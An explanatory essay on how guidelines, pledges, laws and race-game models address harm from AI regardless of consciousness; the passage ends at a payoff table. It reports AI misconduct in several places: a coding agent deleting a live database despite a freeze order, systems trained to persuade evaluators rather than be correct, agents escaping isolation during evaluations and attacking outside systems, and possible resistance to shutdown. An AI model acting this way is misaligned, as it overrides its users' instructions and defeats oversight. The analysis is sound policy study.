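# What guidelines, pledges and laws can and cannot do about harm from AI that need not be conscious

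## How AI can do harm without being conscious

Non-conscious AI risk is the risk of harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause whether or not it has conscious experience. A program that clones a voice for a fraudster or deletes a company's records does the same damage either way. Governments, companies and professional bodies have tried to limit such harm with ethical guidelines (published principles with no legal force), pledges that companies make about their own conduct, and laws. How much harm each can prevent depends on where the harm comes from and whether anyone can enforce the guideline, pledge or law.

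### Consciousness and intelligence

Philosophers call having experiences "phenomenal consciousness". It feels like something to taste chocolate, but presumably it doesn't feel like anything to be a pocket calculator. Intelligence is a different property. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so their definition depends only on what a system can accomplish.

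In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen argues that fear of conscious machines comes from confusing consciousness with intelligence. More intelligent animals seem to have richer inner lives, so people expect AI systems to become conscious as they grow more capable. Nobody knows whether they will. Some theories rule out consciousness in neural networks that run on ordinary chips, and others allow it. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. If the danger depended on whether AI is conscious, safety policy would have to wait for a science of consciousness that does not yet exist.

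VanRullen argues that, to a first approximation, existential risk from AI rises with the system's intelligence and does not depend on whether it is conscious. He defines existential risk as the threat from an artificial system with both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity. If a magic wand made an existing AI system conscious without changing its intelligence, the system would have the same abilities as before and be no more able to overpower people. A more intelligent system, however, could get past more obstacles, possibly including people.

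VanRullen's estimate that current AI is about as intelligent as a cockroach or a mouse is outdated. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records systems that match or beat human baselines on some tests. The argument still holds, because a highly capable system would be dangerous even before it became conscious. A more serious gap is that the definition includes both capability and objective, and intelligence covers only capability. If consciousness changed a system's objective, risk would depend on consciousness too.

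A thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which VanRullen quotes, closes part of that gap. In it, you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. Then someone tells you that the running code also produces machine consciousness. Your prediction should not change, because the code you derived it from has not changed. This seems right, and it applies to the program's objectives as well as its capabilities, since both are in the code. But the thought experiment considers only one fixed program, so it leaves open whether engineers who set out to build conscious systems would produce different programs.

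Others had made the point earlier by analogy. In *Nature* in 2016, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies observed that viruses are dangerous with neither consciousness nor intelligence, and that preventing an AI system from becoming conscious does not prevent it from becoming able to do harm. Tamlyn Hunt, who studies consciousness, compared AI to a nuclear bomb in Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* (2023), and also called for an enforced moratorium on more powerful models. Bombs and viruses do not plan, so the analogies cannot show that a system could plan without being conscious. The virus example does show that plenty of harm needs very little intelligence, which VanRullen's graph leaves out. For harms short of extinction, what a system has access to may matter as much as how intelligent it is.

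### Where consciousness might still matter

VanRullen allows two exceptions, the first of which is empathy. A being that can feel pain may be more reluctant to cause it, so a conscious superintelligence might be less dangerous than a non-conscious one, as Davies had also suggested. At least two companies have made artificial consciousness part of their plan for reducing existential risk. However, humans are conscious and mostly capable of empathy, and they still built nuclear weapons. VanRullen claims only that consciousness could make good behaviour easier to obtain.

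The other exception is that high intelligence might require consciousness. If general reasoning or the ability to monitor one's own thinking depends on it, developers who build non-conscious systems will eventually reach a limit, and those who get past it will have built conscious systems, perhaps without meaning to. Consciousness and danger would then occur together, but the danger would still come from capability. A regulator who measured capability would detect such a system without having to test for consciousness.

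Erik Hoel (2026) argues in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* that AI would be safer if it were provably not conscious, which is nearly the opposite of the empathy argument. Hoel starts with a lookup table, an enormous list that pairs each input with a stored output. Under almost any theory that ties consciousness to a system's inner workings, nothing in the table could make it conscious. Hoel proposes redesigning neural networks to be more like such a table, or removing the structures that popular theories require for consciousness. An AI system with good grounds for believing itself non-conscious would have no moral reason, on its own behalf, to resist being switched off, and it could not conclude that its own welfare outweighs humanity's.

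The proposal depends on several assumptions. Engineers must be able to build such systems without losing too much performance, which Hoel treats as an open problem. The system must come to hold the belief for good reasons and then act on it. Consciousness must also be what gives a being moral status; otherwise the belief would have no bearing on whose interests count. Even if all this holds, the benefit comes mostly from the system's belief, which removes only one cause of bad behaviour. A system could still resist shutdown without any concern for itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, note that a system with the wrong goal might do so simply to keep pursuing that goal. Hoel accepts that deception, misuse by people and the gaming of training rewards would remain.

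People's beliefs about AI consciousness can also matter, whether or not they are true. The neuroscientist Anil Seth warns in his Noema essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that if we grant rights to AI systems, we may be unable to turn them off even when they act against our interests.

### Three sources of harm

Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities they worry about purely by a system's outputs and their effects, and state that the definitions assume nothing about consciousness. They define deception, for instance, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort such harms into three groups by who or what is mainly responsible, which helps governance because it suggests whom a rule should address.

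People can use AI to make deliberate harm cheaper or easier, and the system may work exactly as its developer designed it. According to the World Internet Conference, the FBI has recorded campaigns since April 2025 that use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials and gain access to accounts, information or money. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This ability helps defenders or attackers, depending on who finds the vulnerabilities first.

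**Misalignment or malfunction.** Nobody intends the harm. In July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to pause all code changes. In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Some failures are errors, such as invented facts. Others are cases of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment can arise. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the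 agent ignored it and went to the old place.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that the harm already visible comes from systems that optimise what people told them to. Its examples include trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash while optimising for speed and profit.

When harm builds up from many lawful uses of AI, it is hard to find anyone who did wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Each decision to rely on the tool may be reasonable, and the loss of skill shows only when many such decisions are taken together. Many authors call this "systemic risk", but the European Union's AI Act uses that phrase for the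 risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so "harm from many lawful uses" is less likely to be misunderstood.

These sources of harm overlap, as Grey and Segerie stress. A fraudster may exploit a malfunction, and commercial pressure may lead companies to put a poorly tested agent into thousands of offices at once. Still, distinguishing them helps lawmakers see whose conduct a law could address. Misuse involves a culprit, though often one the law can't reach, while a malfunction can be traced to a developer who could have tested more. When harm is slow and cumulative, there may be nobody a prohibition could sensibly apply to.

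### From guidelines to liability

The instruments for dealing with these harms run roughly from the weakest legal force to the strongest.

| Instrument | What it is | What a developer risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical guideline | A published statement of values or principles | Criticism |
| Voluntary commitment | A specific promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep | Embarrassment, perhaps lost business |
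| Technical standard | A detailed specification of how to build, manage or test something | Loss of a certificate or a customer |
| Disclosure law | A legal duty to publish or report, for example a safety policy or an accident | A penalty for silence or false statements |
| Safety requirement | A legal duty to make the product or its development safe in a stated way | A penalty for falling short |
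| Licence | Permission that a developer must hold before acting | Loss of the right to train or sell |
| Liability | A duty to compensate the people harmed | Damages, after the event |

The ranking is rough, and liability fits it least well. Liability can apply alongside everything ranked above it, and it deters harm only if a victim can show who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that legal liability for many AI harms remains unclear. When several agents interact, it may be hard even to establish where the failure occurred.

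Voluntary standards and guidelines can also influence law, so a guideline that prevents no harm at first may still shape a law that does. A standard becomes mandatory when a statute requires companies to follow it, a technique that *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes as incorporation by reference. Guidelines can also influence law less visibly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the AI Act takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are not legally binding.

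A company can fully comply with a disclosure law by publishing a poor safety plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that existing regulation has few substantive standards. Companies generally must have some kind of safety and security policy, but whether the policy has to be good depends on the jurisdiction. Licensing goes further than either requirement because a developer must satisfy an authority before acting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines a form of licensing built into chips, which would not perform a very large training run without a current electronic licence. The authority would issue the licence after an audit and could revoke it by declining to renew it.

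All of this concerns legal force on paper, and whether a binding rule is enforced is a separate question. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classifies instruments by formal legal status rather than practical effect, which is sensible as long as readers don't confuse the two. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules, while voluntary guidance may explain the same practice in more detail but carry no penalty.

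### The five parts of an enforceable safety requirement

*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the "institutional grammar" of the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, which splits a rule into who it governs, whether they must or may act, the action, the conditions, and an "or else". The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) defines the "or else" as a sanctioning provision tied to the action. A statement without one can still set out what people ought to do, but it is not a rule in the full sense.

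The grammar needs adapting for AI safety because outsiders often can't see a breach. An enforceable safety requirement has to specify who must act, what they must achieve, what test shows whether they have achieved it, who checks, and what the penalty is for a breach. A hypothetical law, written with the deleted database in mind, can serve as an example.

- **Who:** any company that sells an AI agent able to change a customer's live records.
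- **What:** the agent must change nothing once the customer has ordered a freeze.
- **Test:** 1,000 trials on a copy of a working business system, with no forbidden change in any of them.
- **Checker:** a laboratory that the regulator appoints and that writes the trials itself.
- **Consequence:** no sales until the agent passes, and a fine for each customer whose records a sold agent later alters during a freeze.

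Without the consequence, the law is only a detailed guideline. Without the outside checker, the company judges its own compliance. This is a common weakness. Across 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in verification and accountability. Without the test, the company and the regulator can argue indefinitely over whether the agent is safe enough. If the law does not say who must act, the developer of the underlying model and the firm that sold the agent can each claim the other is responsible. A disclosure law on the same subject would require only that the company publish its policy on freezes.

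Even with all five parts in place, the law prevents only what its test can detect. An agent that breaks a freeze 0.3% of the time would complete 1,000 trials without a violation about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If customers ordered a million freezes a year, that agent would violate about 3,000 of them. The law also addresses only one of the three sources of harm. It does nothing about customers who use an obedient agent to forge invoices, or bookkeepers who no longer notice when the figures are wrong.

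## Arguments for acting early and for waiting

The freeze law is easy to draft because an agent has already deleted a database. In 2022, a legislator who wanted to make AI agents safe would have had to guess what the agents would do wrong, what test would catch it and who would sell them. But by the time the answers are known, thousands of businesses may rely on the product. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still change a technology early on, when they know too little about its effects to decide what to change, but by the time they know the effects, changing it has become slow and expensive.

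The Collingridge dilemma doesn't by itself favour acting early or waiting, so an argument from it to early rules needs further premises. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic, the AI company he runs, asked only for transparency in 2023 and 2024.

### The case for acting early

One premise of the argument for acting early is that some harm can't be undone. If a government could always repair the damage afterwards, it could wait and correct problems as they appeared. A company can often restore a deleted database from a backup, but nobody can recall the copies of a powerful model that its developer has published for anyone to download. The extreme case is a system that people can no longer control. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that humanity may get only one attempt at avoiding this,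 because failure would remove the means of correcting it.

Another premise is that vested interests become more entrenched over time. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. According to an essay in New Humanist (Winter 2025), four in five Americans supported the bill, and lobbying by industry groups and companies, including OpenAI, helped to defeat it. More money is at stake now. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was talking of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. This supports acting early, but it also suggests that it may already be too late to do so for the largest companies.

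Laws also take time, so a government that wants a rule in force by the time it is needed has to start writing it before the need is obvious. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with ChatGPT appearing in between. Amodei points out that in four years AI models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the software at the leading developers. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* adds that the statutes and agencies the US government would use in the meantime rest on assumptions from the industrial era. Of the three premises, the slowness of lawmaking seems the hardest to dispute, and it doesn't depend on any catastrophe.

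Some people conclude that developers should stop. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause on the most advanced models, but no pause followed. In Scientific American, Tamlyn Hunt called for a moratorium on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Hunt thought it could be enforced because training needs huge server farms that a state can shut down, by force if necessary. More detailed plans call for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to catch cheating. Supporters point out that humanity has decided against technologies before, including human cloning.

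Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. Using the time to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. He still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Together, these views present a form of Collingridge's dilemma, with no good time for a moratorium because it is too early while models are harmless and too late once rivals are racing.

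### Do states already have a duty to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to address the risk of human extinction from AI.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle, best known from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. The declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. To show that the principle applies beyond the environment, they cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and European rulings on public health. They then argue that warnings from leading AI researchers meet the threshold of "serious or irreversible" threats even though other researchers disagree. They compare the situation to that of small island states in 1991, whose representative said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" in calling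 for action on the climate before the science was as firm as it is now.

The next, difficult step is to show that the precautionary principle *requires* action and doesn't just permit it. Druzin and colleagues rely here on a 2011 opinion about the seabed from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal tied precaution to states' existing duty of due diligence, and held that this duty applies where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Finally, they ground the duty in human rights law, because the right to life obliges states to protect people against threats to their lives, which would include threats from AI.

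The article itself cites much of the authority on the other side. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof, so it is doubtful that a developer must prove a model safe before selling it. The legal scholar James Crawford read the principle as justifying, rather than requiring, regulation under uncertainty. Cass Sunstein's more basic objection is that rules carry risks of their own, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

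The weaker reading looks sound. A state that regulates AI before the science is settled has a respectable legal defence, for instance if a trading partner complains. This helps governments that want to act but puts no pressure on others. Even under the stronger reading, it is largely unclear what a state must do, since it might argue that monitoring and testing amount to due diligence. Compared with the freeze law, it is clear who must act under the claimed duty, but there is no agreed test, no one to check compliance and no penalty.

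### The case for waiting

Amodei, by his account, already believed in 2023 and 2024 that the danger was real. Anthropic expected that future models might help people make biological weapons, or might themselves act in disastrous ways, but it could not say what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could easily have created paperwork while missing the main danger.

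Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, shows how this can happen. Several rules use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) accepts that figure as a temporary criterion but says that compute alone is both too broad and too narrow. A compute threshold can cover a large model that is harmless and miss a smaller one that is good at cyberattacks. A regulator can change a threshold fairly quickly, but changing one set by statute requires the legislature to pass another statute.

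Early rules may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. Large companies can also spare staff for the committees that write the standards. Applying the rule only to the most expensive models removes much of this problem, since few start-ups train them. But as computing gets cheaper, a threshold that nobody updates will eventually reach smaller firms.

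Another argument for waiting is that regulation could delay AI's benefits. Google calls missing out on them "the greatest risk of all". Amodei, who wants more regulation than Google does, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI brings such cures forward, a year's delay will also lead to deaths, although nobody will be able to identify the people who would have been saved. But regulation may not always cause delay. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that many Americans distrust AI and that only swift legislation can restore the trust the industry needs to flourish.

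The New Humanist essay makes a different objection, that frightened people write bad laws. In a moral panic, a small group persuades legislators that a threat is too urgent for ordinary procedure, and the resulting law outlasts the panic. The essay notes that even the AI Act, which it considers fairly democratic, has periodic reviews but no firm expiry date that would force a rethink. It also cites a 2024 report on monitoring the world's AI computing power, which warned that such monitoring could "entrench authoritarian regimes". The objection has no bearing on whether the danger is real, but it is a good argument for expiry dates, public debate and judicial review. The essay itself ends by recommending action with such guardrails.

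The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against drastic early measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. New methods can be invented quickly, but building products on them and reorganising work around them is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that this gives society time to notice harms and adapt. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is limited by the access people give it.

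Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. If criminals use AI to write convincing phishing emails, a government can try to keep capable models away from criminals, or it can help people strengthen email filters and login systems. Controlling the models works only while every developer complies. It also tends to concentrate AI in a few companies, which makes a failure at one of them worse. Better login systems help even if the attacker never used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, for example by funding research on risks and collecting reports of incidents.

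The argument from slow adoption is strong for most of the economy but weaker for the companies that build AI, which have adopted it quickly. If models already write most of the code there, a malfunction can spread through the developer's own systems before hospitals and banks have bought any AI. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests, so slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection. Resilience also takes years to build, and much of the dispute is about which early measures to choose.

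### A worked example

A small calculation makes the disagreement easier to locate. The numbers are invented.

Let p be the chance that a risk is real and L the loss if it is. A rule made now would prevent a share e1 of that loss, and a rule made later would prevent a share e2. If the risk turns out not to be real, the early rule wastes a cost c. (The model ignores the rule's cost when the risk is real, on the assumption that a government would then have to pay it sooner or later.)

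Acting now gains L × (e1 − e2) if the risk is real, which has probability p. It wastes c if the risk is not real, which has probability 1 − p. So acting now is better when

p × L × (e1 − e2) > (1 − p) × c.

The rows below start from p = 0.1, L = 1,000, e2 = 0.3 and c = 15. The first two change only the quality of the early rule, and each of the others changes one more number.

| Case | Expected gain from acting now | Expected waste | Better choice |
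|---|---|---|---|
| Good early rule, e1 = 0.5 | 20 | 13.5 | Act now |
| Poor early rule, e1 = 0.35 | 5 | 13.5 | Wait |
| Poor early rule, but a later one prevents nothing (e2 = 0) | 35 | 13.5 | Act now |
| Good early rule, but p = 0.05 | 10 | 14.25 | Wait |
| Poor early rule, but needless rules cost little (c = 3) | 5 | 2.7 | Act now |

Whether a possible loss of 1,000 justifies an early rule depends on how much more of that loss the rule would prevent than a later one would. With the original numbers, e1 must exceed 0.435 for the early rule to be justified.

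In these terms, Collingridge's dilemma consists of two separate effects. Ignorance lowers e1, because people who don't understand a technology write poor rules for it, and entrenchment lowers e2. People who fear irreversible harm think e2 is close to zero, so they consider even a clumsy early rule worth having. Those who worry more about badly aimed laws may think e1 is below e2, perhaps because a bad statute would block a better one. In that case, no value of p or L can justify acting early.

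The model includes only one chance to act early and one to act late, whereas governments can revise their decisions. It also assumes that waiting reveals whether the risk is real, but for slow harms, such as doctors losing skills they no longer practise, the evidence may stay ambiguous for years.

### Rules that gather evidence and rules with a trigger

Many proposals try to get the benefit of acting early without committing to a detailed rule too soon.

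Amodei's version starts with disclosure. Developers publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and legislators use this information to write narrower, better-aimed rules. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. In the example's terms, disclosure should raise e2 because it prepares the government to act well later, but this works only if somebody does act. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the time for binding rules had come and worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

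An "if-then" rule sets a response in advance, to take effect when the technology reaches a specified point. For example, *if* a model can give a novice expert-level help with making a biological weapon, *then* its developer may not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to obtain that help. Google wants every frontier developer to publish a framework with risk thresholds and a matching safeguard for each, and several companies already make promises of this form.

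The rule is attractive because people who disagree about p can still agree on it. A sceptic who thinks the capability will never arrive expects the rule to require almost nothing beyond testing. This is the case in the last row of the table, where lowering c makes even a poor rule worthwhile.

But under an if-then rule, the duty never begins if the test misses the capability. The safeguard must also exist by the time the developer needs it, and requiring it by law doesn't ensure that it will. The timing of the test matters too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls during internal evaluations and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule triggered only by public release would have had no effect on that incident.

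Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. An expiry date makes a law easier to correct, and a staged release does the same for a model, but neither helps if the first mistake is irreversible.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

By late 2026 the largest American developers mostly agreed that some public oversight should exist, but they disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies. The table draws on that comparison and on the proposals of Anthropic and Google. Microsoft's entry comes from a 2023 document.

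| Company | Who would check | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified third parties, under government authority | Yes, for four named risks |
| OpenAI | An expanded federal testing centre, plus independent auditors | Not addressed |
| Google | An industry-funded body under federal supervision, plus audit firms | Companies certify themselves |
| Microsoft | A new regulator that licenses models and data centres | Yes, by refusing a licence |
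| Meta | Government staff may see partly trained models | No review before release |

Anthropic bases its proposal on the US aviation regulator. Outside testers would examine any model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. The government could block a model that failed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes limiting how fast AI can improve itself and placing outside evaluators inside each company. Anthropic has already begun bringing in such evaluators voluntarily.

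OpenAI moved the furthest. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported the change in September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the requests: testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before deployment. The word "gate" suggests that a model that fails would not be released, but Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's main policy statements did not address whether the federal testing centre could halt a release. OpenAI describes state laws as a bridge to a national standard, while *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's president helps to fund a political group that wants federal law to override state AI laws.

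Google proposes an organisation modelled on the bodies through which American stockbrokers and electricity companies regulate themselves under federal supervision. At first, annual audits would check only whether a company had followed its own framework. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report, which would stay confidential. An outsider therefore could not tell a good framework from a poor one that the company had followed.

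Meta rejects any review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead. The prevailing view in Washington was closer to Meta's. On 29 September the White House gathered technology leaders around an accord. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, its terms left companies to police themselves.

Karpf objects that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow, and asks why the industry should regulate itself at all. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* makes the related criticism that Google, by separating frontier dangers from everyday ones, influences which harms lawmakers treat as special. These are good reasons to examine who would write the tests and sit on the boards, but they don't show that the proposals are wrong. A company may ask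 for regulation because it expects it anyway and wants rules it can accept, or because it fears its rivals' recklessness and wants rules that bind everyone, itself included.

### What argument cannot settle

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate p. The New Humanist essay reports a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if built, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. It gives Amodei's figure for a civilisation-scale catastrophe as 10–25%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of doom well below 1%. These estimates concern somewhat different events, but they vary widely. In the worked example, the good early rule is worth having only if p is above about 7%, so people who accept every other number could still disagree about what to do.

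L raises questions of fact and also two questions of value that more evidence about AI won't answer: how many delayed cures should outweigh a small chance of extinction, and how much weight people not yet born should receive.

The effects of rules are easier to study. Researchers can check whether companies do what they promised, whether regulators impose penalties and whether tests find the dangerous behaviour they look for. Their findings can change whether it is better to act early or wait. If companies complied with the good early rule only half the time, and its effect fell in proportion, e1 would drop from 0.5 to 0.25. A later rule would achieve 0.3, so waiting would be better in this example.

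## Models of competition and penalties

How often companies comply with a rule depends partly on what they gain by breaking it. In a race to build the most capable AI, that gain can be large even for a developer that wants safe systems, because a careful developer may lose to a careless one. Economists and computer scientists have built simple mathematical models of such races. The models help to work out when a developer gains by cutting back on safety and how large a penalty would have to be to prevent that, though they can't predict what a particular company will do.

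### A race between two teams

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If s is the winner's safety level, the winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

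A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start at complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, which raises its expected benefit by about 0.01. It also accepts a 1% risk of disaster if it wins. Since it wins about half the time, the risk lowers its expected benefit by about 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by lowering its safety, and its rival can make the same calculation.

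Each team keeps gaining from further cuts until both reach s = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, so winning is worth only half as much, and another cut of 0.01 would add 0.005 to a team's expected payoff and take 0.005 away. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, so both would have been better off staying safe.

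For n teams, the equilibrium safety level is the smaller of µ / (e × n) and 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
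| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Less enmity, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters more, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With five teams, each wins less often, so its own recklessness harms it less. Less enmity makes winning less urgent. With a higher µ, capability matters more to the outcome, so a team gains less by cutting safety. Extra teams can reduce the danger in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner is then likely to be very capable, and capable teams take fewer risks.

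Later models mostly suggest that laws making developers disclose their capabilities would reduce risk. In the 2013 model, such information can increase risk, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports a finding that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it deploys, because the rival has no chance to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to disclosure laws because real developers adjust their plans repeatedly, while the teams in the 2013 model choose only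 once.

### When a disaster would hit everyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger would not stop the race by itself. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system with a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and your staying out of the race would not lower that chance. Your expected loss from the catastrophe is then the same whether you race or wait, however large it is, so only the prize affects your decision. Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

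Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms race "because other firms are racing."

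Fudenberg and Koh find nearly the opposite. In their model, a low risk of disaster leads to permanent racing, a high risk rules it out, and in between the firms may settle into either racing or restraint. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what one developer's restraint can achieve. Tan's developers expect the rival to go ahead regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends on how far the leading firm has run ahead of safety research, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer, including itself. A company's belief about whether stopping would change anything therefore matters more than its estimate of the danger.

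Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on that question. Three labs racing at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario. If a common rule holds all three to the research pace that is best for them as a group, the chance falls to about 6%. If one lab alone adopts that pace, its rivals slow down only partly and the chance falls to 57%. Restraint by one lab therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction that the common rule does. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more hopeful about a company that convincingly commits to caution, because they expect its competitors to slow down too. Competitors also slow down in Gan's model, but not enough to match the effect of the common rule.

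Gan also tests a rule that requires every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, up from 5%, but doesn't limit speed. The labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Gan likewise expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The exact percentages are unreliable because the starting risk is assumed. But the common rule still cuts a starting risk of 25% to about 4%, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on assuming a high starting risk.

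Competition can delay deployment instead of producing a race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, and deployment can then come too late.

### When regulating a race helps

The race models described so far assume that developers calculate their best strategy, but a group around the computer scientist The Anh Han assumes that they imitate each other. In evolutionary game theory, players in a population use fixed strategies and tend to copy those who are doing better. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this to developers who either always or never follow safety precautions. Safe developers lose some of their payoff to the precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones move faster, for example at speed 1.5, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have gained.

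Suppose the race is short, so the final prize is much larger than any income along the way, and the risk of a setback is 60%. The table gives one developer's expected prize per unit of time, counting a safe developer's solo win as 1.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

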